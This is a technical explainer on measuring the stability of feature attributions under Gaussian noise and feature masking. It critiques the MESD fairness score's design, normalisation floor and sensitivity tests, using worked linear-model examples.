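# Measuring the stability of feature attributions with Gaussian noise and feature masking, and choosing the distance between explanations

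## What a stability score measures and the parts it is built from

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to that prediction. A stability score measures how much those numbers change when a tester makes a small deliberate change to the input (a perturbation) and explains the changed input with the same method. Two published scores can rate the same explanation method quite differently because they use different definitions of a small change to an input and a large change to an explanation.

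### Attribution vectors and how explainers produce them

Suppose a lender's model takes four features of an applicant: income, debt-to-income ratio, length of credit history and savings. For one applicant it returns an approval probability of 0.80. For a reference applicant with average values on all four features it returns 0.50. An explainer, which is any method that produces attributions, might split the gap of 0.30 into

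$$\phi = (0.20,\ -0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.05).$$

This list, one number per feature, is the attribution vector. For example, income adds 0.20 to the probability relative to the reference applicant, and the debt ratio subtracts 0.10. The reference applicant is the baseline, the set of values that stand in for missing features. Zero and the training-data mean are common baselines.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, write the requirement that the entries add up to the gap as

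$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_j = f(x)-f(x'),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $n$ the number of features. Their smallest example shows how much depends on $x'$. Take a model that multiplies its two inputs, and explain its output at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the method called Integrated Gradients returns (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1, 0) it returns (0, 1), since only the second feature now differs from the baseline. Both vectors are correct for their own baselines.

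Integrated Gradients is one of three explainers that recur in work on stability, along with SHAP and LIME.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order (24 orders for the loan applicant), and assigns each feature the average change in the prediction when it is added. Features that have not yet been added take their values from background records, which are the baseline. A version called TreeSHAP computes the average exactly for models built from decision trees. KernelSHAP works with any model but usually estimates the average from a random sample of feature subsets, so two runs on the same applicant can differ.

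LIME draws random variants of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants near the input. Its coefficients are the attributions. On tabular data, LIME typically draws the variants from statistics of the training data and needs no single baseline. However, it draws new variants on every run, and Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that the coefficients for one input can change in size or even sign between runs.

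Integrated Gradients requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x;x') = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

It depends on the baseline and involves no random sampling; software approximates the integral with some 20 to 300 steps.

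### Why similar inputs should have similar explanations

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), which introduced the first formal stability measure, gives two arguments for wanting explanations to be stable. The first is that an explanation presented as valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point. The second is that people who use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour on nearby inputs need it to hold for those inputs too. For example, a loan applicant who learns that debt counted against the application will naturally assume that it would still do so if their income were a few pounds higher.

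Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *MESD* that a model violates procedural fairness if its explanations are stable for one demographic group but unstable for another, even when its predictions pass statistical fairness tests.

Researchers disagree on what stability requires. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) collects several definitions. One requires similar instances to have similar explanations. A narrower one requires explanations to change little when *unimportant* features vary slightly. This is awkward to test because the tester must already know which features are unimportant, and would normally use an attribution to find out.

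Stability may not always be desirable. Suppose a tiny rise in the debt ratio carries the applicant across a threshold in a decision tree, and the model then relies on savings instead of income, so an accurate attribution should change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola see no absolute answer to whether stability is desirable, and say it depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone debugging the model probably wants to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone trying to understand the model and the phenomenon it describes wants the influences that persist across nearby inputs, and may reasonably ask for explanations that are more stable than the model itself.

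### Stability is not faithfulness

A stability score does not measure faithfulness, which is the degree to which an attribution describes what the model does. An explainer that ignores its input and returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for every applicant is worthless, but it gets a perfect score on any perturbation test because its output never changes.

Sarpong and Commey describe experiments in which something close to this happened. The experiments tested guided backpropagation, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a classification. When the experimenters replaced the classifier's learned weights with random values, the highlighted regions looked much the same. These experiments varied the model, whereas a stability test varies the input, but they show that an attribution can stay steady for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

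Tests of faithfulness compare the attribution with the model's behaviour. One standard measure, infidelity, subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and averages the squared error

$$\Big(I^{\top}\phi - \big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\Big)^2,$$

that is, the gap between the change in output that the attribution implies and the change that occurs. Such measures can miss instability altogether. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, coarsened the age feature in an income classifier and found that the quality of LIME's linear fit stayed essentially constant while its attributions moved.

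Making an attribution more stable need not make it less faithful, however. According to Sarpong and Commey, averaging an attribution over nearby inputs reduces its largest changes and, under certain conditions, does so without raising infidelity. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) offer their stability index for use alongside tests of faithfulness.

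### The five choices in a perturbation test

Write $\tilde{x}$ for a perturbed copy of the input $x$. The drift is the distance $d$ between the two attribution vectors:

$$D(x,\tilde{x}) = d\big(\phi(x),\phi(\tilde{x})\big).$$

A stability score combines the drifts over a neighbourhood into one number, which is higher when the explanation is more stable. The neighbourhood is the set of perturbed inputs that count as close to $x$ in the test. Building the score requires five choices: how to generate neighbours, which of them to discard, how to normalise the attributions, which distance to use, and how to combine the distances.

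The simplest way to generate neighbours is to add Gaussian noise to each feature. Popoola and Sheppard combine noise with masking, which replaces a randomly chosen feature's value with its baseline. Both operations can produce unrealistic applicants, such as one with a very low income and enormous savings. The training data contains no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate, and the change in the explanation may reflect this more than anything about the original applicant. Vascotto and colleagues therefore also test neighbours that lie part of the way towards a typical real record, which keeps them on-manifold, meaning that they resemble the training data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use only real records as neighbours for categorical data, where a small continuous change has no clear meaning.

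If a perturbation turns an approval into a refusal, a change in the explanation is justified. Many tests therefore apply a prediction filter, which discards perturbed inputs for which the model predicts a different class. Vascotto and colleagues use one and tune their perturbations so that on average at least 95% of the perturbed inputs pass. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect attacks on networks of connected devices, requires the class to stay the same and the model's confidence to shift by at most 0.05. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues against defining stability by small input changes alone and proposes a measure based on the similarity of the model's outputs. A filter limits the score to inputs for which the prediction holds, and for an applicant near the approval threshold these can be a small share of the nearby inputs.

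**Normalising attributions.** Explainers do not share units. In Patel's set-up KernelSHAP returns differences in probability, while a LIME coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature, so a raw drift of 0.05 means different things for each. A common remedy divides every entry by the sum of the absolute values:

$$\hat{\phi}_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_i|}.$$

After normalisation, the loan applicant's vector becomes (0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1). This keeps the signs and proportions but removes the overall size, so if a perturbation doubled all four attributions, the normalised drift would be zero. When the original entries are all tiny, normalising can make negligible changes look large. Sarpong and Commey's checklist of what a study should report includes normalisation and whether the study used signed or absolute values.

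The choice of distance between explanations determines which kinds of change a stability score can detect. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* therefore reports four measures, and their results differ noticeably for the same perturbations.

Most tests combine the distances by taking their mean over the neighbourhood, which describes typical behaviour. The alternative is to take the maximum. If 99 perturbations leave an explanation unchanged and one shifts it by 1, the mean drift is 0.01 and the maximum is 1. A maximum over random draws is only a lower bound on the worst case, because no finite sample covers every direction in a high-dimensional input space, as noted in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). Its tests also search for the perturbation that changes the attribution most while leaving the prediction unchanged.

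Scores that use the mean can still differ depending on whether they average before or after converting drift to stability. Popoola and Sheppard convert each drift $D$ to $1/(1+D)$ and then average, while Sengupta and colleagues average the drifts first and then convert. For drifts of 0 and 2, the first method gives about 0.67 and the second gives 0.50. Averaging last never gives a lower score than averaging first, because $1/(1+D)$ is convex.

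### Five ways to compare two attribution vectors

Let $a$ be the original attribution vector and $b$ the vector for a perturbed input, each with $n$ entries.

The **L1 distance** adds up the absolute differences:

$$d_1(a,b)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}|a_j-b_j|.$$

It does not depend on how the change is spread across features, so a shift of 0.2 in one attribution counts the same as shifts of 0.1 in two. For vectors normalised as above, it lies between 0 and 2.

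The **Euclidean distance**, or L2 distance, squares the differences before adding them:

$$d_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_j-b_j)^2}.$$

Squaring gives one large shift more weight than several small ones with the same total. This distance does not depend on the order of the features, so a shift that displaces income as the top reason counts the same as an equally large shift that leaves it on top.

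The **cosine distance** depends on the angle between the vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(a,b)=1-\frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\lVert a\rVert_2\,\lVert b\rVert_2}.$$

Cosine distance runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for vectors that point opposite ways, and it does not depend on their lengths. It is undefined when either vector is all zeros, and it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that going through a third point is never shorter than going direct. Sengupta and colleagues assume that rule in their theoretical results and treat cosine as a supplementary measure of changes in direction.

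The **Spearman rank correlation** replaces each attribution with its rank. If $r_j$ and $s_j$ are the ranks of feature $j$ in $a$ and $b$, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho(a,b)=1-\frac{6\sum_{j}(r_j-s_j)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is a similarity, so a test that needs a distance uses $1-\rho$. It ignores the size of the gaps between attributions, so a swap between two neighbours in the ranking counts the same whether their attributions were nearly equal or far apart. Testers often rank absolute values, in which case it also ignores signs. Vascotto and colleagues average $\rho$ over a neighbourhood and give the range of the result as 0 to 1, but $\rho$ can fall as low as −1 when a ranking reverses, so the average can be negative.

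The **Jaccard overlap of the top $k$ features** compares only the leading features. With $T_k(a)$ for the set of $k$ features that have the largest absolute attributions in $a$,

$$J_k(a,b)=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{|T_k(a)\cup T_k(b)|}.$$

This is also a similarity, so the distance is $1-J_k$. It ignores the order of the top $k$ features and everything ranked below them. The choice of $k$ matters most when there are few features. For the loan applicant, $k=4$ would always give an overlap of 1. The measure is also coarse. With $k=5$, a perturbation that replaces one of the top five features lowers the overlap from 1 to 4/6, with no possible value in between.

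## The MESD score: Gaussian noise and feature masking in one perturbation

MESD, short for Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity, is a fairness measure that Popoola and Sheppard published in March 2026. It compares the stability of a model's explanations across groups of people, using a stability score for each person. The score uses perturbations that combine Gaussian noise with masking. An earlier study by Pawlicki, described by Conti and colleagues, tested the two operations separately, adding Gaussian noise to the inputs of SHAP in one test and inserting medians at random in another.

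### From one input to one score

The tester first explains the original input $x$ with both SHAP and LIME, normalises each attribution vector by the sum of its absolute values, and takes a weighted average of the two:

$$e(x)=\lambda\,\hat{\phi}^{\,\mathrm{SHAP}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\hat{\phi}^{\,\mathrm{LIME}}(x),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

Next come $K$ perturbed copies of the input. For each copy the tester draws a noise vector $\eta$, whose entries have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ (the noise scale), and a mask vector $m$, whose entries are 1 with probability $p_m$ (the masking rate) and 0 otherwise. With $b$ for the baseline, the copy is

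$$\tilde{x}=x+\eta-m\odot x+m\odot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A feature with $m_j=0$ keeps its value and receives noise, so it becomes $x_j+\eta_j$. For a feature with $m_j=1$ the original value cancels, leaving $b_j+\eta_j$.

The tester explains every copy in the same way, measures the Euclidean drift from the original explanation, and converts each drift to a stability value before averaging:

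$$D_k=\lVert e(x)-e(\tilde{x}_k)\rVert_2,\qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+D_k}.$$

An explanation that never moves scores 1. The result depends on $\sigma$, $p_m$, $b$ and $K$, all of which the tester has to choose.

The case for averaging two explainers comes from a related measure for a single protected attribute, Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, cite a result that the average of several explanations can be more stable than any one of them. Their own experiment gave this idea mixed support. They tested whether explanations were equally stable for two groups in data about criminal reoffending (the Recidivism dataset). For a logistic regression, the p-value was 0.96 with SHAP, 0.01 with LIME and 0.27 with the average. For a neural network, the p-values were 0.25, 0.008 and 0.002. Averaging gave the lowest p-value for the neural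 network, but for the logistic regression it missed a difference that LIME alone had detected.

Averaging also tends to raise the score. By the triangle inequality, the drift of the average is at most the weighted average of the two separate drifts, and it is smaller when SHAP and LIME move in different directions. SHAP values shown alone may therefore be less stable than the score suggests.

### Does a masked feature keep its noise?

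The perturbation formula sets a masked feature to $b_j+\eta_j$, but Popoola and Sheppard also state a separate masking rule that sets it to exactly $b_j$. Anyone reimplementing the score has to choose one.

GESD points towards the exact rule. Its formula is

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot(x+\epsilon)+(1-M)\odot b,$$

with $M_j=1$ for a feature that stays and $M_j=0$ for one that goes. Here the mask removes the noise along with the original value. Making the MESD formula agree would take one small change, from $m\odot x$ to $m\odot(x+\eta)$, so the leftover noise may be a slip. It is still a legitimate perturbation, with a history of its own.

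Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) had already used a baseline with added Gaussian noise, which they call a noisy baseline, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. The MESD formula gives the same perturbed input, $b+\eta$, when every feature is masked. They added the noise because a fixed baseline takes no account of noise in the input or in the baseline itself, and they used it to measure infidelity, not stability. On images of handwritten digits, infidelity under this perturbation was 4.12 for the plain gradient, 2.75 for Integrated Gradients and 0.51 for an explanation they derived to minimise it.

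The difference in purpose matters more than the difference in formula. Yeh and colleagues measure infidelity with "significant" perturbations, such as moving the input to a baseline, which should change the output, and they test whether the attribution predicts the size of that change. They measure sensitivity, their counterpart of instability, with insignificant perturbations, which should leave the explanation roughly unchanged. MESD uses a significant perturbation but counts any change in the explanation as instability.

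Leftover noise can also change the score sharply when attributions are normalised. In the earlier example of $f(x)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, SHAP, like Integrated Gradients, returns (0.5, 0.5). If the first feature is masked under the exact rule, the product and both attributions are zero, so normalisation divides zero by zero. Under the formula with noise, the masked feature has a tiny value $\eta_1$, and both attributions are tiny and equal. Normalisation scales them to (0.5, 0.5) if $\eta_1$ is positive and to (−0.5, −0.5) if it is negative. The drift is 0 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second, so the same masking operation scores either 1 or 0.41 depending on the random sign of $\eta_1$.

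### A linear model worked by hand

A linear model is the easiest place to see how much of the score comes from noise and how much from masking, because its exact attributions are known. Let

$$f(x)=0.8x_1+0.4x_2+0.5x_3-0.2x_4,$$

and explain its output at $x=(1,\,-0.5,\,2,\,0.3)$ with a baseline of zero. The exact attribution of feature $j$ is its weight times its value, $w_jx_j$, which gives

$$\phi=(0.80,\ -0.20,\ 1.00,\ -0.06).$$

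The entries add up to 1.54, which is $f(x)-f(0)$. Their absolute values add up to 2.06, so the normalised vector is (0.388, −0.097, 0.485, −0.029). To keep the arithmetic short, we leave LIME out for now and score only this exact attribution.

Adding the noise $\eta=(0.05,\,-0.10,\,0.08,\,0.02)$ changes the input to (1.05, −0.60, 2.08, 0.32). Its attributions are (0.84, −0.24, 1.04, −0.064), or (0.385, −0.110, 0.476, −0.029) after normalisation. No normalised attribution changes by more than 0.013. The Euclidean drift is 0.016, so the score is 1/1.016, or about 0.98.

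Now keep the same noise and mask feature 3 as well. Its value falls from 2 to 0.08 and its attribution from 1.00 to 0.04. The other three attributions are the same as with noise alone, but the absolute values now add up to only 1.184, so normalisation gives

$$(0.709,\ -0.203,\ 0.034,\ -0.054).$$

The drift is 0.565 and the score is about 0.64. Under the exact rule, with feature 3 at 0 instead of 0.08, the score would be 0.62, so the leftover noise makes little difference in this example.

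About a third of the squared drift comes from feature 1, which was not masked. Its contribution to the output rises only from 0.80 to 0.84, but its normalised attribution rises from 0.388 to 0.709 because the total has shrunk.

Repeating the calculation with each feature masked in turn gives the following results. The noise is the same in every row.

| Masked feature | Original attribution | Drift | Score |
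|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| Feature 4 | −0.06 | 0.033 | 0.97 |
| Feature 2 | −0.20 | 0.093 | 0.91 |
| Feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.454 | 0.69 |
| Feature 3 | 1.00 | 0.565 | 0.64 |

The more important the masked feature, the worse the score, even though the explainer is equally correct in every row. Masking an unimportant feature has almost no effect on the score.

The MESD algorithm has no prediction filter, so all of these copies count towards the average. Suppose the model approves an application when its output is above 1. It approves the original, with an output of 1.54, and the copy with noise alone, with an output of 1.576. When feature 3 is also masked, the output falls to 0.576 and the model refuses the application. A score based on these two copies would be 0.81. A prediction filter would discard the masked copy because the decision changed, and the score would rise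 to 0.98.

The GESD paper requires perturbations small enough that $f(\tilde{x})\approx f(x)$, but its algorithm has no step to enforce this. Conti and colleagues cite a related objection from Agarwal and co-authors, that an older stability measure assumes a model behaves similarly on two nearby inputs. Masking makes that assumption less safe, because it can move the input far from the original. In the example, noise alone moves the input a Euclidean distance of 0.14, while noise with feature 3 masked moves it 1.92.

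### Why an exact attribution has to move

The link between importance and drift is a consequence of what these attributions are supposed to mean. Among the requirements that Sarpong and Commey list is missingness, the rule that a feature whose value equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero. Integrated Gradients obeys missingness because its formula multiplies by the distance between the feature's value and its baseline, and for a linear model the formula reduces to

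$$\phi_j=w_j(x_j-b_j).$$

SHAP with a single fixed baseline gives the same answer.

Masking feature $j$ sets $x_j$ equal to $b_j$. Missingness then requires the feature's attribution to be zero, whatever it was before. In the worked example, the attribution of feature 3 has to fall from 1.00 to 0 under the exact masking rule, or to 0.04 with the leftover noise.

An explainer that still returned the original vector after feature 3 was masked would be wrong. The entries would add up to 1.54, although the gap they are meant to explain is now 0.576, and feature 3 would get the largest attribution even though it now contributes almost nothing. MESD would give this explainer a perfect score of 1 on the masked copy, and the correct explainer 0.64.

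It is possible to work out how much drift an explainer cannot avoid. Under the exact masking rule, the normalised attribution of feature 3 drops from 0.485 to 0. The absolute values of the normalised entries must still add up to 1, so the other three have to grow by a total of 0.485. The Euclidean drift is smallest when they share this growth equally, which gives

$$D\ \ge\ 0.485\times\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{3}}\ \approx\ 0.56.$$

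So no explainer that starts from this vector and satisfies missingness can score above about 0.64 on the masked copy.

The argument holds even if the explainer and the tester use different baselines, at least for a linear model. SHAP often measures contributions relative to the average of some background records, $\mu$, while a tester might mask with zero. Masking feature $j$ with $b_j$ then changes its attribution from $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$ to $w_j(b_j-\mu_j)$. The new attribution may not be zero, but it still moves by $w_j(x_j-b_j)$.

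Some explainers measure a different quantity, which need not change when the input does. Sengupta and colleagues illustrate perfect stability with a linear model and an explainer that returns its gradient. The gradient is the model's weight vector $w$, which is the same at every input, so neither noise nor masking can change it. On the model above, this explainer would score 1 on every row of the table. It correctly describes how fast the output changes with each feature, whereas the products $w_jx_j$ describe how much each feature has contributed relative to the baseline.

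Yeh and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second kind global, and they recommend comparing the two separately because they capture different things. The MESD ensemble can average one of each, because SHAP returns contributions while LIME, in set-ups like Patel's, returns slopes. For a linear model, LIME's slopes would be constant apart from sampling error, so with equal weights on the two explainers, the drift from masking feature 3 would halve to 0.282 and the score would rise from 0.64 to 0.78. The model and both explanations would be unchanged, so the improvement would come entirely from the averaging.

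Infidelity, by contrast, is zero for the same masked copy. The perturbation lowers the output by 0.964, from 1.54 to 0.576, and multiplying the weights by the change in each feature predicts the same fall.

A low score can still indicate a faulty explainer. An explainer can be erratic on masked inputs, and the score combines that drift with the drift that a correct explanation would show. Yeh and colleagues note that some explanations are sensitive "by their very nature", because the model itself is sensitive. With masking, the tester deliberately causes some of that sensitivity. Reporting the noise-only copies separately from the masked ones would at least show which operation lowered the score. On a linear model, where the exact attribution is known, a tester could also subtract the drift that attribution would show.

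### Why the score cannot fall below one third

Normalisation limits how large the drift $D$ can get, so the score $1/(1+D)$ cannot approach zero, although Popoola and Sheppard say it does when explanations are very unstable.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the explanations of the original and perturbed inputs. Each is a normalised vector, or a weighted average of two normalised vectors, so its absolute values add up to at most 1. Its Euclidean length is therefore also at most 1, because the sum of squares can never exceed the square of the sum of absolute values. By the triangle inequality,

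$$D=\lVert u-v\rVert_2\le\lVert u\rVert_2+\lVert v\rVert_2\le 2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{1+D}\ge\frac{1}{3}.$$

Every term in the average is at least 1/3, so the score is too. It equals 1/3 only if, in every perturbed copy, a single feature holds the whole attribution and its sign reverses. A more plausible failure is that the whole attribution moves from one feature to another. If this happens in every copy, the drift is $\sqrt{2}$ and the score is 0.41, even though the two explanations have nothing in common.

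GESD does not have this floor because it leaves the attributions unnormalised and uses the L1 distance. Its formula gives 0.89 for noise alone and 0.48 with feature 3 masked when applied to the exact attributions in the worked example. However, these scores depend on the units of the model's output. If the output were ten times larger, they would fall to 0.45 and 0.08, while the MESD scores would stay the same. Normalisation makes scores comparable across models with different output scales, but compresses them into the range from 1/3 to 1.

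In practice the range is often even narrower, because explanations that spread their attributions over many features have shorter Euclidean lengths. If $n$ features have equal absolute attributions of $1/n$, the length of the vector is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reversing the sign of every attribution, an almost complete failure of stability, then produces a drift of $2/\sqrt{n}$. The score is 0.50 with 4 features and 0.83 with 100, which most readers would take to mean good stability.

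The same thing happens with masking. Suppose a linear model has $n$ features with equal absolute attributions, and the tester masks $k$ of them exactly, with no noise on the rest. The attributions of the masked features go to zero, and the others grow from $1/n$ to $1/(n-k)$ in absolute value. Adding up the squared changes gives a drift of

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{k}{n(n-k)}}.$$

If the tester always masks a quarter of the features, the score is 0.78 with 4 features, 0.89 with 20 and 0.95 with 100. In all three cases the explainer is exact and loses the same fraction of its attributions. It is therefore unsafe to compare MESD scores between datasets with different numbers of features, or between a model that relies on two features and one that relies on twenty.

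### Comparing groups of people

The score is meant to compare intersectional groups, which combine several protected attributes, such as race and gender. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes MESD as the first measure of procedural fairness designed for such groups. MESD averages the scores separately for each combination of group and true outcome, adjusts the estimates for small groups, and gives extra weight to gaps that involve the least stable groups. On the Recidivism data, Popoola and Sheppard report average scores for four groups under each of four training methods. White women had the lowest average under every method, with 0.73 or 0.74 under the three existing methods and 0.89 under Popoola and Sheppard's own, which includes MESD among the quantities it optimises. The other groups' averages were between 0.84 and 0.92. Popoola and Sheppard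 attribute the low scores to the small number of white women in the data, but a small sample only makes an average less certain and does not in itself lower it.

Such a gap can also arise when every attribution is exact. If a model's predictions depend on one or two features for one group and on many for another, masking will lower the first group's score more. Masking will also lower a group's score more if its members tend to have values further from the baseline, because it changes those values more. These would be real differences in how the model treats the groups, and perhaps worth knowing about, but they would not mean that one group receives less reliable explanations. Group averages of the combined score cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Scoring the groups again with noise alone would show how much of the gap depends on masking.

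## Choosing the noise scale, the masking rate and the baseline

Setting MESD's noise scale σ and masking rate $p_m$ to the same small value, such as 0.1, can produce a test in which the noise hardly matters. The distance between the original input and an average perturbed copy shows why.

### How far a perturbed copy moves

Under the MESD formula, feature $j$ of a copy differs from the original by

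$$\tilde{x}_j-x_j=\eta_j+m_j(b_j-x_j).$$

To get the expected squared displacement, square this and average. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on the mask, so the cross term vanishes. The mask entry $m_j$ is either 0 or 1, so $m_j^2=m_j$, which averages $p_m$. Adding up the $n$ features gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert_2^2=n\sigma^2+p_m\sum_{j=1}^{n}(b_j-x_j)^2.$$

Under the exact masking rule, masked features carry no noise and the first term shrinks to $(1-p_m)n\sigma^2$, a minor difference when $p_m$ is small.

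Now suppose the tester standardises the features, rescaling each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and masks with the mean. Then $b_j=0$, the average of $x_j^2$ over the dataset is 1, and the expected squared displacement averages

$$n(\sigma^2+p_m).$$

The noise contribution is proportional to σ², while the masking contribution is proportional to $p_m$. With 12 features and σ = $p_m$ = 0.1, noise contributes 0.12 and masking contributes 1.2, about 91% of the total.

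That total averages over very different copies. The chance that a copy has no masked feature at all is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%.

| Masked features | Share of copies | Average squared displacement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 28% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.12 |
| 2 | 23% | 2.12 |
| 3 or more | 11% | 3.40 |

Displacement matters because it limits how far an attribution can drift. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that for Shapley values with a fixed baseline

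$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})\rVert_2\le 2L\sqrt{n}\,\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert_2,$$

where $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in the input. The bound applies to raw attributions, whereas MESD normalises them, and Lin and colleagues describe it as conservative. In the four-feature linear model worked by hand earlier, $L$ is 1.04. The bound allows a raw drift of 0.58 for noise alone and 8.03 when the tester also masks feature 3. The actual raw drifts are 0.07 and 0.96. The bound is about eight times too generous in both cases, but it gets the proportion right: adding the mask multiplies both the displacement and the drift by about 14.

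Noise and masking contribute equally to the average displacement when $\sigma^2=p_m$, so σ and $p_m$ need to be chosen together. A masking rate of 0.1 moves the input as far, on average, as noise with σ = 0.32. Matching noise of σ = 0.1 would require lowering $p_m$ to 0.01, but then 89% of copies would contain no masked feature, and a run of 20 copies would include only about two that do.

The tester can avoid the problem by drawing a fixed number of noise-only copies and a fixed number of masked ones, and reporting a separate score for each kind. This also removes a source of chance. With 12 features, $p_m$ = 0.1 and 20 mixed copies, the number of noise-only copies has a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 2, so two applicants with equally stable explanations can get different scores because one had more noise-only copies. When there are few features, the tester can mask each one in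 turn.

Separate scores would still not be comparable across all applicants, because the masking term depends on how far an applicant's features are from the mean. It is 0.3 for an applicant who is half a standard deviation from the mean on all 12 features, and 4.8 for one who is two standard deviations away on all of them. The noise term is 0.12 for both.

### What the masking rate does to the score

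The four-feature linear model shows how strongly $p_m$ alone can affect a score. We use the exact attributions, add no noise, and average the score over every mask except the one that hides all four features, because the normalised vector is undefined for that mask.

| Masking rate | Expected score |
|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.78 |

For comparison, noise of σ = 0.1 with no masking gives about 0.96.

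Popoola and Sheppard describe masking as a check that explanations remain consistent when "certain nonessential inputs are missing", but their formula masks every feature with the same probability, whether or not it is essential. Masking only the two minor features of the linear model would raise the expected score at $p_m$ = 0.1 from 0.92 to 0.99. This would be closer to the stated purpose, but the tester would again need to know which features are minor.

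### MESD's sensitivity tests

Popoola and Sheppard tested how their measure responds to several of these choices on Adult Income, a census dataset for predicting who earns a high income. They tracked only the final MESD value, which is the weighted gap between groups, and not the stability score. If a larger σ lowered every group's average stability score from 0.95 to 0.60, the explanations would be far less stable, but the MESD value would not change.

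The paper gives no value for $p_m$ and does not vary it in any test. It also does not state the default σ or whether the features were standardised.

The first test varied $K$, the number of perturbed copies per person. MESD rose from 0.0019 with 5 copies to 0.0023 with 20, then stayed level up to 50. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that too few copies lead to an underestimate of instability. This seems inconsistent with the formula, because a person's score is an average over the copies and so has the same expected value for any $K$. Using fewer copies makes the score noisier, and noise in group averages tends to widen the absolute gaps between them, which would raise MESD at $K=5$. The rise of 0.0004 may well be chance, since the standard deviation of MESD across five splits of the same dataset in the paper's main results was between 0.0001 and 0.0017, depending on the training method.

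$K$ matters more for one person's score than for a group average. In the linear example with $p_m$ = 0.1 and no noise, the score of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 5 copies, 0.03 with 20 and 0.02 with 50. Averaging over a large group removes most of this error, so the levelling-off at 20 copies does not show how many copies an individual explanation needs.

The second test raised σ from 0.01 to 0.5. MESD rose from 0.001 to 0.006, and a simpler variant, which takes the largest gap between any two groups, rose from 0.002 to 0.008. Popoola and Sheppard say that MESD, the weighted version, is more resistant to noise because it grows more gradually. Its absolute increase was smaller (0.005 against 0.006), but its proportional increase was larger (sixfold against fourfold).

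How to interpret this test depends on the missing $p_m$. If it was 0.1 and the features were standardised, masking supplied 99.9% of the squared displacement at σ = 0.01 and 29% at σ = 0.5. The total squared displacement would have grown only 3.5-fold while σ grew 50-fold, and the test would have compared a neighbourhood made almost entirely by masking with one made mostly by noise. Popoola and Sheppard warn that a large σ pushes copies into distant regions, where a change in the explanation reflects a real shift in the data. By the same reasoning, their warning also applies to a masking rate of 0.1, which produces the same squared displacement as σ = 0.32.

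In the third test, which compared explainers, SHAP alone gave the highest MESD values, and an equal mixture of SHAP and LIME fell between the two, somewhat below their average. Popoola and Sheppard infer that SHAP is inherently more sensitive to perturbation than LIME. *Explainability in action*, a study of explanations for healthcare models, measured sensitivity directly and found the opposite. It added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the inputs of a random forest. SHAP's explanations generally changed less than LIME's, and LIME's sensitivity varied more between patient records.

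The two results are compatible. A wide gap between groups does not imply low stability overall. Masking also forces SHAP's contributions to change but need not affect LIME's slopes, and *Explainability in action* used no masking. With noise as small as 0.01, some of the change in LIME's slopes may also come from its own random sampling. *Explainability in action* presents its scores as valid for its fixed perturbation protocol and does not extend them to realistic changes in a patient's condition.

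In the last test, Popoola and Sheppard masked with zero, the mean and the median in turn, and found no difference. If they had standardised the features, this was nearly inevitable. The mean of a standardised feature is zero, so two of the three baselines were the same. The median would have differed little. For a feature with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, the average squared distance to a baseline is

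$$s_j^2+(b_j-\mu_j)^2,$$

so a median 0.3 standard deviations from the mean adds only 9%.

The same result would be more surprising with features in their original units. Suppose age has a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 14. Masking it with zero, an unrealistic age for an applicant, produces an average squared displacement about nine times that of masking with the mean. But noise of σ = 0.5 is only six months of age in those units. Whether the test is informative about baselines therefore depends on a preprocessing step that the paper does not describe.

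### Other evidence on the baseline

Most research on baselines is about the baseline an explainer uses to compute attributions, not the values a tester substitutes for masked features. Its findings apply to masking tests only when they are about how a replacement value changes the model's input.

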